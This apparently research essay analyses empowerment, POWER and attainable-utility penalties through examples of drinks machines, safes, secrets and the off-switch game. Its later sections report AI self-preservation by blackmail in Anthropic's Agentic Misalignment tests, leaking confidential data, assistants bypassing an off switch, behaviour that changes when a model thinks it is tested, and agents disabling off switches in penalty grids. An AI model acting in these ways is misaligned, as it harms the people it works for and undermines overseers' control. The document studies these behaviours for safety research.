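B(s) is this quantity calculated with an upper limit on the error rate, which comes from Heitzig and Potham's measure. We set B(s) to zero when that limit is no better than guessing. The calculation assumes that no outcome satisfies two goals.

I(A → ξ) is the directed information from the person's actual actions to what follows. A goal can affect the world only through actions, so the outcome can't contain more information about the goal than the actions convey. E(s), the closed-loop, state-based empowerment, is the maximum of this directed information, so it can't be smaller than I(A → ξ).

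| Customer | Floor from attainment, B(s) | Goal revelation | Directed information | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Clara | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Of the four figures, only the floor differs between Ben and Clara. If the cleaner had swapped just two labels, a customer who trusted them would get the right drink for two of the four goals. The floor would be 0.21 bits, and the other three figures would still be 2 bits.

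Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a general version of Clara's case. Rearranging which goal leads to which sequence of events leaves goal revelation unchanged but can reduce the chance of attaining each goal to zero. In their example, an interface gives users what they want 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that doesn't depend on the goal. Its goal revelation is 0.9 bits and its floor is 0.53. After they swap its two functions, goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, but no user succeeds and the floor is zero. The error in their example is in the machine, but a user with the matching false belief about a correctly wired machine would do just as badly.

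Some assistants are trained to make a user's actions informative about their results. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues credit Reddy, Levine and Dragan with noticing in 2022 that shuffling the keys of an interface doesn't change how much information the user's commands carry about their results. An assistant that maximised only this information would have no reason to prefer the arrangement the user expects.

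Empowerment can also be high when goal revelation is zero. In another example, a robot can let a person either operate seven switches that are irrelevant to their goals or pursue any of four goals. The switches give the person eight choices at each of three steps, which amounts to 9 bits of empowerment. Pursuing the goals gives only log₂ 13, or 3.7 bits, because the person can reach one of four goals at one of three times, or reach none, which makes 13 possible histories. A robot maximising empowerment would therefore choose the switches, and the person would be unable to reach any of the goals.

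### Agreement in random environments

Those examples are deliberately extreme, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, a person chose among eight actions with uncertain effects on five outcomes, each a possible goal. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation was 0.497 and the floor was 0.274.

The state with the highest empowerment also had the highest goal revelation in 58% of the environments. The state with the highest floor also had the highest goal revelation in 42%. Two unrelated rankings of 50 states would agree on the best one only 2% of the time, so this agreement is well above chance, though Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare it to a coin flip. On average, the state with the highest floor ranked at the 96th percentile for goal revelation.

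The simulated people always chose the action most likely to achieve their goal, so they all resembled Ben. If they had acted on swapped labels, their attainment would have fallen while their empowerment stayed the same. The agreement between the measures therefore applies to people who understand their options. Anthropic's model Claude carried out the derivations and wrote the code under one author's direction, and the authors take responsibility for both. Readers can easily check the small examples by hand.

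### POWER

Turner and co-authors proposed a goal-based measure in 2019 to study whether AI systems would tend to seek power. POWER is the average value that an optimal agent can obtain from a state, over a distribution of goals. They express goals as reward functions, which give each state a number. The definition is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward in the current state, and V*(s) is the greatest total reward the agent can expect from that state onward. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer change it, and the fraction in front converts the total to an average reward per step. E is the average over reward functions.

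Suppose each drink's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and a customer keeps receiving the reward of whatever drink they got. POWER is then the average of the highest of four such numbers, which is 0.8. Because V* is calculated using the best action for the true state, POWER is the same for all three customers.

The power-seeking theorems of Turner and co-authors also assume that the agent sees the whole state. Turner and Tadepalli state this limit in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* and note that the real world is not fully observable. They illustrate the original argument with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. For every set of rewards that makes death the best outcome, swapping death's reward with the cherry's or the apple's gives two sets that favour staying alive.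 Most sets of rewards therefore favour going right.

### Putting beliefs in place of states

Replacing the state s with the agent's belief b extends POWER to an agent that can't see the state. The value of a belief is the greatest reward the agent can expect given that belief. At the drinks machine, belief-state POWER is 0.8 for Ben and 0.5 for Anna, who expects the average of the four rewards from every button.

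The argument about swapping rewards also carries over. For example, suppose an agent that never observes anything can go left, where it can pull either of two levers, or right, where there is only one. Each lever leads to one of two outcomes with equal probability, and all six outcomes are different. The agent knows the probabilities but not which outcome it will get, so each lever is worth the average of its two rewards. Swapping rewards between levers shows that going left is best for two-thirds of reward functions. Belief-state POWER is 0.617 on the left and 0.5 on the right.

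If the agent knew in advance which outcome each lever would produce, its average POWER on the left would rise to 0.667. On the right it would stay at 0.5, because the agent has no choice there that the information could improve.

Belief-state POWER still doesn't account for error. Clara expects a reward of 0.8, like Ben, but she always gets one of the three drinks she didn't choose, and their average reward is 0.4. That is less than Anna gets by guessing, because the swapped labels mean Clara never gets her favourite.

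### Why free information never lowers expected POWER

Free information never lowers average belief-state empowerment, and the same is true of POWER. The proof is short. Fix a reward function and a plan π. The plan's expected reward under belief b is

V^π(b) = Σₛ b(s) V^π(s)

The value of a fixed plan π, V^π(b), is linear in the belief b. The value of b is the value of the best plan, V(b) = max over π of V^π(b). Since the maximum of linear functions is convex, V is convex in the belief.

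Now let the agent make a free observation o, after which its belief is bₒ. If its probabilities are right, these beliefs average out to b. Let π* be the best plan before the observation. Then

V(b) = V^π*(b) = Σₒ p(o) V^π*(bₒ) ≤ Σₒ p(o) V(bₒ)

The middle step uses linearity. The last step holds because the agent can keep its old plan after any observation and will change it only for a better one. The inequality holds for every reward function, so it also holds for POWER, which averages over them.

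The statistician I. J. Good published this argument in 1967. David Blackwell had proved a stronger result in the early 1950s. He showed that information source A is at least as valuable as source B for every possible decision if and only if B can be imitated by adding noise to A.

The theorem also shows that information is worthless if the same plan stays best after every observation, since the two sides are then equal. For example, opening the wall to look at the lamp switch's wiring raised average belief-state empowerment without changing what the woman would do. If lit and dark each have a random reward between 0 and 1, her POWER is 0.583 before she looks and still 0.583 on average afterwards.

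Heitzig and Potham's measure doesn't have this guarantee, because it takes a logarithm. Suppose a machine offers 15 drinks, a customer knows every button, and there is a 50% chance that the machine is unplugged. Her possible goals are the 15 drinks and having no drink. With ζ = 2, each chance of success is squared, so her sum is 1 + 15 × 1/4 = 4.75 and her power is 2.25 bits. If she looks at the plug, she will have 4 bits if the machine is plugged in and 0 if it isn't, an average of 2. Looking takes no effort and doesn't affect how often she gets her drink, yet it lowers her expected power.

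The 2025 version would give a robot even more reason not to let her look. To protect people with little power, this version converts each person's sum X into roughly −1/X before adding people together. The robot's score would fall from −0.21 to −0.53 if she checked the plug. Heitzig and Potham say that their formula for people who can't see everything makes the robot averse to people's uncertainty. That is true of the unlabelled buttons, but here the robot would score higher by leaving her uncertain.

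### Choosing the goals

The result of a goal-based measure depends on which possible goals are listed. Suppose each drink comes in a red, blue or white cup at random, and each combination of drink and cup counts as a separate goal. Ben then reaches each of 12 goals with probability 1/3. With ζ = 2, his power under the 2025 formula falls from 2 bits to 0.415, although nothing about the buttons has changed. Anna's falls from −2 bits to −3.58. The gap between them remains 4 bits, so in this case the comparison is more reliable than either figure alone. Heitzig and Potham warn against treating every state as a goal for a similar reason.

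POWER has the same difficulty with irrelevant details. In *TurnTrout comments on Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a critic debating Turner (TurnTrout) imagines a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, every sequence of actions leads to a different state. If the rewards of all states are also independent, every state the student can reach at a given time has equal POWER, even if the student has closed off careers in some of them. Turner replies that this is a strange way to model a student and that his conclusions hold for many other distributions of rewards. The critic answers that a state specifying the position of every atom would have the same effect.

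A small version of this problem arises if the drinks machine records which button each customer pressed. As with the digits on the safe's display, Anna then has as much belief-state empowerment as Ben. If every combination of button and drink has its own random reward, her POWER rises from 0.5 to about 0.65 while Ben's stays at 0.8, which cuts his measured advantage by about half.

### Modelling the person

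These measures also need a model of how the person behaves. A robot that assumes everyone can work the machine will score Clara at 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham warn that a robot could end up with a convenient but inaccurate model of people and so overestimate their power. POWER avoids modelling mistakes by assuming an optimal agent, so Clara's error doesn't affect it.

Records of what people wanted and what they got can provide a check. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive another lower limit on goal revelation from two statistics: how often people attain the goal they pursue, and how many of the N possible goals a typical outcome satisfies. If these are P and K, the chance of success by luck is K/N, and goal revelation is at least

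P log₂(P / (K/N)) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P) / (1 − K/N))

For Clara, P is zero and K/N is 1/4, which gives 0.415 bits. The limit is above zero because failing every time departs from chance, just as succeeding more often than chance does. One therefore also has to check whether P is above or below K/N. Anna succeeds exactly as often as chance predicts and Clara succeeds less often, so the machine's owner could tell Anna's ignorance from Clara's error without asking either of them how they think the machine works.

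However, the owner would have to ask each customer which drink they wanted and keep a separate record for each one, because one Ben and three Claras together succeed 25% of the time, the same as four Annas. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also advise against rewarding an AI system for a good score on this measure, since the system might then learn to distort the records.

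## Secrets: private information between agents

The value of a secret depends on who else knows it and how they respond, whereas a drinks machine or a safe works the same way however many people know what its buttons do.

Suppose a man discovers that a town councillor has a gambling debt, and he wants her to vote for a new road. If he threatens to reveal the debt, she votes for the road with probability 0.9. If he says nothing, the probability is 0.1. With her vote as the outcome variable, this is the same channel as the lamp that does the opposite of what it should one time in ten, so the man has 1 − h(0.1) = 0.53 bits of influence over her vote.

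A newspaper then reports the debt. The councillor no longer has a secret to protect, so she votes for the road with probability 0.1 whether or not he threatens her. His influence is therefore zero, although he still knows about the debt and could send her the same message.

| Influence over the vote (bits) | State-based | Belief-state |
|---|---|---|
| He hasn't discovered the debt | 0.53 | about 0 |
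| Only he and the councillor know | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| The debt is public, and he knows that | 0 | 0 |
| The debt is public, but he hasn't heard | 0 | 0.53 |

In the first row, state-based empowerment counts a threat that he could have made only by luck, as it did with the safe. In the third row, state-based empowerment falls, which it never did when someone learned a combination. What the public knows is part of the state of the world, so the measure changes with what other people learn but not with what he learns. In the last row, he overestimates his influence, as Clara did at the drinks machine.

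The councillor can also remove his influence herself. If she would vote for the road with probability 0.1 even when threatened, the secret gives him no influence over her vote, even though nobody else knows it. He also loses his influence if he carries out his threat, because he then has nothing left to threaten her with.

### When others know what an agent knows

Free information never lowers what a single agent can expect to achieve, because the agent can always ignore it. But other people may react to the agent having it.

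Suppose a man wants someone to look after his house while he is away. The house has a safe that sounds an alarm after one wrong code. He decides whether to hire a sitter, and she then decides what to do. The table gives the payoffs.

| What happens | Owner | Sitter |
|---|---|---|
| He doesn't hire her | 0 | 0 |
| He hires her and she looks after the house | 2 | 2 |
| He hires her and she opens the safe | −10 | 5 |
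| He hires her and she enters a wrong code | 0 | −5 |

If she doesn't know the combination, she would almost certainly lose 5 by trying to open the safe, so she looks after the house. The owner can predict this, so he hires her and each of them gets 2. If she knows the combination and he knows that she does, he expects her to open the safe and doesn't hire her, so both get zero. Promising to leave the safe alone wouldn't help, because once she was inside she would gain by breaking her promise. If she knows the combination and he doesn't suspect it, she gets 5.

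Learning the combination therefore gains her 3 if she can hide that she knows it and loses her 2 if she can't. Her belief-state empowerment also rises in the first case and falls in the second. If the outcome variable is which row of the table occurs, she has one bit when she is hired without the combination, because she can either look after the house or set off the alarm. With the combination, she has 1.585 bits if the owner doesn't suspect her and zero if he knows.

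The rule about free information fails here because the owner responds to what the sitter knows. His suspicion can also hurt a sitter who knows nothing. If he believes there is a probability p that she knows the combination, hiring her is worth 2(1 − p) − 10p to him, so he won't hire her if p is more than 1/6.

He could also change the combination before he leaves, which would make her knowledge useless and let him hire her safely. So a combination is more dependable than a secret only while nobody responds to the leak.

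### An off switch and an assistant with private information

The sitter loses out because her interests conflict with the owner's. If two agents want the same thing, private information instead raises the question of who should decide.

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a robot that can act at once, let a person decide whether to switch it off, or switch itself off. The robot wants what the person wants but is unsure what that is. If the person is rational and knows everything relevant, the robot never has a reason to avoid the off switch.

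*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, AAAI 2025) drops the assumption that the person knows everything. The person and the AI assistant each observe only part of the state. The assistant then acts, asks the person, or switches itself off. If it asks, the person either lets it act or switches it off. Both receive the same payoff.

In one of their examples, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant writes code that suits either the older version (legacy code) or the newer one (modern code), and only the assistant knows which it has written. All four combinations are equally likely. Running the code gives these payoffs, and not running it gives zero:

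| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user knows only her version number when she decides. The code would give an average of −1 on version 1.0, so she refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. Their average payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user answers as before, and the average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Garber and colleagues prove that no other pair of strategies does better. The assistant therefore bypasses the off switch half the time, even though the user is rational and shares its goals.

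The user's empowerment over whether the code runs is one bit when the assistant asks and zero when it doesn't. The best strategy raises her average payoff from 1 to 1.75 but lowers her average empowerment from one bit to half a bit.

### More information, less deference

Garber and colleagues show that the assistant can always defer without loss if it knows nothing relevant that the user doesn't. They also show that the assistant never needs to defer if it already knows everything relevant that the user knows.

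Full communication has the same effect, and whoever receives the information can make every decision. If the assistant could tell the user which code it had written, it could leave every decision to her, and the average payoff would be 2, the highest possible. If the user could instead tell the assistant her version number, it could decide everything itself with the same average payoff.

One might expect that giving the user more information would always make the assistant defer more. Garber and colleagues disprove this with three equally likely versions and two types of code:

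| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user sees only the first digit of her version number, the assistant should always ask. She agrees only if she has version 2.0, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the whole number, the assistant should run type A immediately and ask only about type B. She then agrees if she has version 1.1 or 2.0, and the average payoff is 4/3. With the extra digit, they can run the code in every case except the one that loses 5, but only if the assistant stops asking about type A. If it kept asking every time, the average payoff would be 7/6.

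The opposite changes can also reduce deference. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant may ask less often after it loses information, after it gains a limited ability to send messages, or after the user loses some of her information. But if both sides play optimally, more information or communication never lowers their expected payoff.

This guarantee depends on the user understanding what the assistant's question implies. In the first example, a user who knows the assistant's strategy can tell from the question that the code is modern. Garber and colleagues show that if the user ignores such clues, giving her more information can make both her and the assistant worse off.

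Swapping the two payoffs for version 1.0 in the last table would give the assistant a reason to hide the version number's second digit from the user. Suppose she decides whether to agree based only on her version number. If she sees just the first digit, she agrees only on version 2.0. The assistant then does best to run type B without asking and ask her about type A, for an average payoff of 1.67. If she sees the whole number, she also agrees on version 1.1, because the two types average +0.5 there. But the assistant asks only about type A, which has a payoff of −2 on that version, so the average payoff falls to 1.33.

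These games have only one round, and there is no penalty for asking. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice. They also note that the shared payoff may leave out things the person cares about, so the best strategy in the game may not be the one she would want.

### Models that discovered an affair

The assistant in these games shares its user's goals. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) tested what language models do with a secret when their instructions or continued operation conflict with their employer's plans.

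Each of 16 models played Alex, an AI agent that oversees email at a fictional company and can send messages without approval. The emails show that an executive, Kyle Johnson, plans to replace Alex that afternoon and is having an affair. The researchers varied two conditions. In one, the company was about to replace the model. In the other, the model had instructions to serve American interests while the company was turning towards a global strategy.

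The researchers wrote the emails to suggest that only blackmail would work. Other employees had already tried to change Kyle's mind, the rest of the board could not be reached, and his likely successors agreed with him. The researchers ran each model 100 times per condition, and another model classified the responses.

| Blackmail rate (%) | Replacement and goal conflict | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
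| Claude Opus 4 | 96 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87 | 63 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 86 | 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80 | 0 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 | 66 |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 67 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 10 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 9 | 0 |
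| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 0 |

In a control version with neither condition, no model blackmailed anyone, although the models still had the compromising information. In a separate scenario, every model sometimes leaked confidential blueprints to a rival company that shared the model's assigned goal, even with a guarantee that nobody would replace the model.

All the models in a given condition had the same secret and the same email account, yet their blackmail rates ranged from 0 to 96%. Empowerment describes what an agent could do with a secret, so it can't predict which models will use one. The rates don't measure empowerment either, because they count attempts, and a model's influence would depend on how often Kyle gave in.

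Some models used the secret without making a threat. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.6 told Kyle's wife about the affair in a message disguised as an automated alert, and in another, Gemini 2.5 Flash told all the employees. Both gave up the chance to bargain over the secret and relied on the damage disclosure might do.

Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage lowered its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. A weakness of such instructions is that the model still has the secret.

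### How realistic the scenario was

Anthropic acknowledges that the experiment forced models to choose between failure and harm. The experiment also placed the important facts side by side, which may have prompted the models to use all of them. The researchers had repeatedly revised the scenario to make two Claude models misbehave more often, so the rates don't estimate how often blackmail would happen in ordinary use. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real deployments.

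The models may also have suspected that they were being tested. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider this possibility first, it concluded in 65% of 500 runs that it was being evaluated and in 21% that the deployment was real. It blackmailed in 6.5% of the first group and 55.1% of the second. The experiment may therefore underestimate how often the model would blackmail in reality, but a model's stated reasoning may not match what drives its behaviour.

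The blogger nostalgebraist objected that the scenario was obviously fake. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, replied that this objection demanded too much rigour, and that many real events would look just as fake by the same standard. He also doubted that models see through such scenarios well enough to invalidate the results. Defenders of the experiment add that it only had to show such behaviour was possible, and that a well-trained model shouldn't blackmail anyone even in an artificial scenario.

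One critic tried a more ordinary version of Anthropic's scenario, in which a company was switching an AI feature to another supplier's model. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in only one of 30 runs, though ten of those runs did not include the affair. When the affair was included, the model often leaked it to other employees. In one variant, removing a line that told the model to consider what its situation meant for its goals ended the self-preserving behaviour in all ten runs. Removing the same line from Anthropic's scenario did not stop the blackmail, so the wording of the prompt explains only some of the behaviour.

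A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the experiment was meant to produce results "visceral enough to land with people", including policymakers. That helps explain why the researchers chose such a dramatic scenario, though it doesn't affect the counts.

### Models of 2026

Claude models since Haiku 4.5 no longer blackmail in the original test, and all have a perfect score, according to Anthropic's companion post to *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which has the same title. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues attribute the earlier behaviour mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, with no examples of tool use. They think that, in an unfamiliar setting, Claude 4 treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in fiction might.

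Kutasov and colleagues found that training on similar scenarios in which the model behaved well lowered the misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons lowered it to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advised users about their own dilemmas, worked equally well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a rate near zero after training on scenarios like the test, but it still misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations, so its low rate on the test is weaker evidence of what it would do with other secrets.

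Other developers' models vary widely in how often they blackmail. *From 8B to Frontier*, an independent 2026 study that was not peer reviewed, reran the scenario on 22 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 blackmailed in at most 1% of runs, even when told that nobody would review their actions. Kimi K2.6 did so in 71%, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 95% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 99%.

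Claude Sonnet 4.6 also identified the scenario as a test, which may partly explain its low rate. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being in an evaluation raised its blackmail rate from zero to about 7%. That is far below the 2025 rates, but it shows that a score of zero can depend on whether the model thinks it is being tested. Testers can't directly observe what the model thinks about this, so the model has private information too.

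Lynch and colleagues also searched for new failures in simulated workplaces. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file and helped a user blackmail a fellow board member into changing a vote. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 believed that its fictional employer was publishing a misleading safety result. The simulation blocked it from contacting outsiders, so it gave the evidence to a hesitant employee who could contact them, and helped her word a question for researchers at other companies.

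Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures, so these cases show what can happen but not how often. Each model ran the second scenario 20 times, and none sent confidential information outside the company more than three times.

### Modelling the other agents

A version of belief-state empowerment for several agents would have to average over what the others know and how they will respond, as well as over the state of the world. With one other person, the channel becomes

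p(s | a) = Σ b(r, k) π(c | a, k) p(s | a, c, r)

The sum runs over r, the state of the world apart from the other person's mind; k, what that person knows and believes; and c, their response. The agent's belief b covers both r and k, and π gives the probability of each response. Much of a secret's power depends on π, and EELMA's developers acknowledge that their method misses such indirect influence.

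Suppose the man with the secret thinks there is an even chance that the councillor's debt is already public. If he threatens her, he expects her to vote for the road with probability (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5, compared with 0.1 if he says nothing. His belief-state empowerment is 0.15 bits. If he could secretly find out whether the debt was public, it would rise to 0.27 bits on average. But if he asked around and a journalist became curious, he might lose even the 0.15 bits. The calculation therefore has to include what others learn from his inquiries.

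In the house sitter example, the owner decides whether to hire the sitter based on what he thinks she knows, so k must also include his beliefs about her knowledge. If she wonders whether he suspects her, her beliefs must include beliefs about his. These beliefs about beliefs can continue indefinitely, so whoever builds the model has to decide where to stop.

The other person's responses also depend on what they expect the agent to do. The user in the off-switch game can learn something from the assistant's question only if she knows in which situations it asks. Channel capacity is calculated using the most informative mix of actions, which the assistant may have no reason to use. If it did use that mix, its questions would mean something different, and the user's best answers could change.

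One could estimate the responses from records of how people have behaved, as long as the new agent doesn't change that behaviour. Otherwise, one would have to find an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing their own strategy alone. A game can have several equilibria. Blackmailers may make threats that succeed if they expect councillors to give in, but make none if they expect them to refuse. The same secret could therefore give its holder 0.53 bits of influence in one equilibrium and none in another.

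## Penalties: an agent that is charged for gaining power by learning

A developer who worries about what an agent might do with a password or a secret can try to discourage it from gaining any power, for example by subtracting a penalty from its reward whenever an action changes how much it could do. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues considered penalising empowerment, reasoning that an agent with more control tends to cause larger side effects. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, objected that empowerment depends too much on how one encodes the agent's actions. Their method, attainable utility preservation, penalises changes in the agent's ability to pursue a range of goals.

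### The penalty and its baseline

Turner and colleagues give the example of a factory robot whose designers have specified its reward badly. The designers can correct the reward after a mistake, but by then the robot may have broken expensive equipment. To keep the robot able to pursue the right goal, even though nobody has managed to write that goal down, they choose a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. They then charge the robot for changing its ability to pursue them:

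Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect for auxiliary goal i if it takes action a in state s and pursues that goal as well as possible from then on. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing for one step. The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

where R is the reward for its task and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The division keeps the result from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards.

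The baseline is what would happen if the agent did nothing, and the agent recomputes it at every step. If the agent compared the present with the starting state, it would be penalized for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If it compared the present with a world in which it had never acted, it might rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break.

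The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch just before its designers use it can pursue almost every goal better than if they had switched it off. If only losses counted, the penalty for disabling the switch would be zero.

Turner and colleagues tested the method on five small grids, with 30 random auxiliary goals. They checked, among other things, whether the agent would push a crate irretrievably into a corner, bump into a person or disable its off switch. The full method got the best possible outcome on all five grids, while a version that penalized only losses of power disabled the off switch. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) reports that a single auxiliary goal was enough in larger simulated worlds. But the agents in the five grids could see everything except the clock, so they had no combination or password to discover.

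### The price of reading a note

Suppose a note with a safe's four-digit combination lies on a desk. An agent can read it now or do nothing, and someone will take the note away after this step. The keypad allows one attempt. The only auxiliary goal is to have the safe open, which is worth 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it doesn't. Turner and colleagues don't consider such a case, but their formula gives these figures if one ignores discounting:

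| | Value after reading | Value after doing nothing | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-state values | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Belief-based values | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |

True-state values are calculated as if the agent enters the right code, even if it hasn't read the note. Belief-based values reflect that, without the note, the agent has to guess. The two kinds of empowerment differ in the same way.

Turner has published versions of the method that differ on this point. The 2019 paper assumes that the agent sees the whole state, so applying it unchanged to the note means using true-state values. His 2018 post *Towards a New Impact Measure* defines goals over the agent's actions and observations and averages over what the agent expects to observe. That version uses belief-based values, so it would penalize the agent for reading the note.

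The size of the penalty also depends on the other auxiliary goals, because the formula divides by the agent's total ability to pursue them. The table shows how much reading the note reduces the agent's reward when λ is 0.67, the default in the 2019 experiments, and completing the task is worth 1.

| Auxiliary goals | Charge with belief-based values |
|---|---|
| "Safe open" only | about 6,700 |
| 30 goals with random rewards for an open and a closed safe | about 0.22 |
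| "Safe open" and 29 goals the agent can already achieve with certainty | about 0.02 |

In the second row, about half the goals favour a closed safe, so the combination doesn't help with them. With true-state values, the penalty is zero in every row.

### When the note stays on the desk

If nobody takes the note away, the agent can read it at the next step, so doing nothing now only delays opening the safe. With Turner and colleagues' discount factor of 0.996, the belief-based penalty falls from 0.9999 to about 0.004.

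This is reasonable in one sense, because an agent that can read a safe's combination whenever it likes can already open the safe, as in Moore's example of a person with the combination on a piece of paper. But it also means that an agent receives almost no penalty for reading passwords in a file that stays accessible to it. The penalty is high only if the agent is about to lose access to the file or doesn't know that the file exists.

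Suppose instead that a cleaner will throw the note away in five steps. The penalty for reading it now is still only 0.004, because the agent could read it at the next step, but by the sixth step having read it will make a difference of almost 1. Turner and colleagues describe the same weakness with the off switch. An agent that disables the switch when it could still do so at the next step receives a penalty of 1, although the lasting difference is worth 250. They fix this by comparing what the agent could do after several steps of waiting. For the note, a long enough wait would restore nearly the full penalty if the cleaner is coming, but not if the note stays on the desk.

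An agent can also avoid most of the penalty by luck. If there is a 1% chance that a piece of paper contains the combination, the penalty for reading it is about 0.01. If the combination is there, the agent isn't penalized further, because the next baseline starts from its new beliefs. *Towards a New Impact Measure* describes a similar reset when an agent unexpectedly sees a person preparing to switch it off.

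However, the agent is penalized for forgetting. If it permanently deletes the combination from its memory after finishing its task, its chance of opening the safe falls from 1 to 0.0001, so it receives another penalty of 0.9999. Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, asked Turner about a related problem from Krakovna's work. A robot opens a door, and the wind will now blow in and break a vase. Closing the door would save the vase, but the baseline already includes the broken vase, so the robot is penalized for closing it. Turner said he didn't yet know a cleaner way to keep the benefits of this baseline while avoiding such cases.

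### If information is free

If the penalty uses true-state values, an agent can collect passwords, camera access and other people's secrets without being penalized for what it learns. The penalty applies only if the agent's actions also change the physical options, for example by logging in to a server or breaking a lock.

Using true-state values even gives the agent a reason to collect information, because it is penalized for mistakes. If the agent enters a wrong code and the keypad shuts down, its true-state value for an open safe falls from 1 to 0, so it receives a penalty of 1. If it enters the right code, it receives no penalty. An agent that expects this will want to find the combination before it touches the keypad.

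An agent that doesn't know the combination couldn't calculate these penalties itself. A developer could calculate them in a simulation, where the true state is available, and use them in training. But if the agent could see the penalty for each code before choosing one, it could find the combination by looking for the only code with no penalty.

### If information has a price

With belief-based values, the penalty also applies to harmless learning. Suppose an assistant has an auxiliary goal of bringing its user the drink she wants, but doesn't know whether that is tea or coffee. It has an even chance of choosing correctly. If this is its only opportunity to ask her, asking raises that chance to 1 and incurs a penalty of 0.5. Reading the instructions for a machine is penalized in a similar way. Yet *The Value of Information and Control*, a section of an AI textbook, explains that the best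 plans often include actions whose only purpose is to find something out, such as checking for smoke.

The incentive to stay ignorant can also defeat the penalty's original purpose. Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel along one of two corridors. One corridor contains a vase that the robot would knock over, but the robot doesn't know which one. A monitor shows both corridors, but only until the robot's next step. The robot's reward for the delivery doesn't depend on the vase.

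One auxiliary goal is to keep the vase intact, which the robot can do for certain by staying where it is. Setting off without looking lowers the chance of keeping the vase intact from 1 to 0.5, so the penalty is 0.5. Looking at the monitor carries no penalty. If this is the only auxiliary goal, the robot looks first and takes the safe corridor.

Suppose we add two auxiliary goals that each require the robot to reach the far end without breaking the vase. Without the monitor, the robot has a 0.5 chance of achieving either. Looking raises both chances to 1, for a total penalty of 1, while setting off blindly leaves them at 0.5 and still incurs a penalty of only 0.5. The robot therefore sets off without looking and breaks the vase half the time. With true-state values, it would look first, because looking would incur no penalty and choosing the wrong corridor would incur a penalty of 3.

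### What published work has addressed

The published discussion of attainable utility preservation mentions learning mainly in passing. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner predicted that the method would steeply penalise general self-improvement, and that an agent would make only the small improvements its task required. By the same reasoning, the method should penalise gaining a widely useful skill more than gaining a narrow one. In the 2019 paper, Turner and colleagues speculate that a few goals related to the task would be enough to make an agent cautious when it can't see the whole state, but they don't test this.

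In a discussion under *Attainable Utility Theory*, a post on the idea behind the method, one participant argued that losing access to a goal in a maze feels like a setback only once a person understands the maze well enough to see what has happened. But the same participant added that this account of impact wasn't about how new information changes strategies.

*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) deals explicitly with knowledge, though mostly the knowledge of others. An epistemic side effect is an unintended change in what an agent knows or believes. The paper shows that an existing method for avoiding physical side effects can also avoid some epistemic ones in certain cases. Such a method might stop a robot from leaving the note where a visitor could read it, but whether the robot itself should read the note is a separate question.

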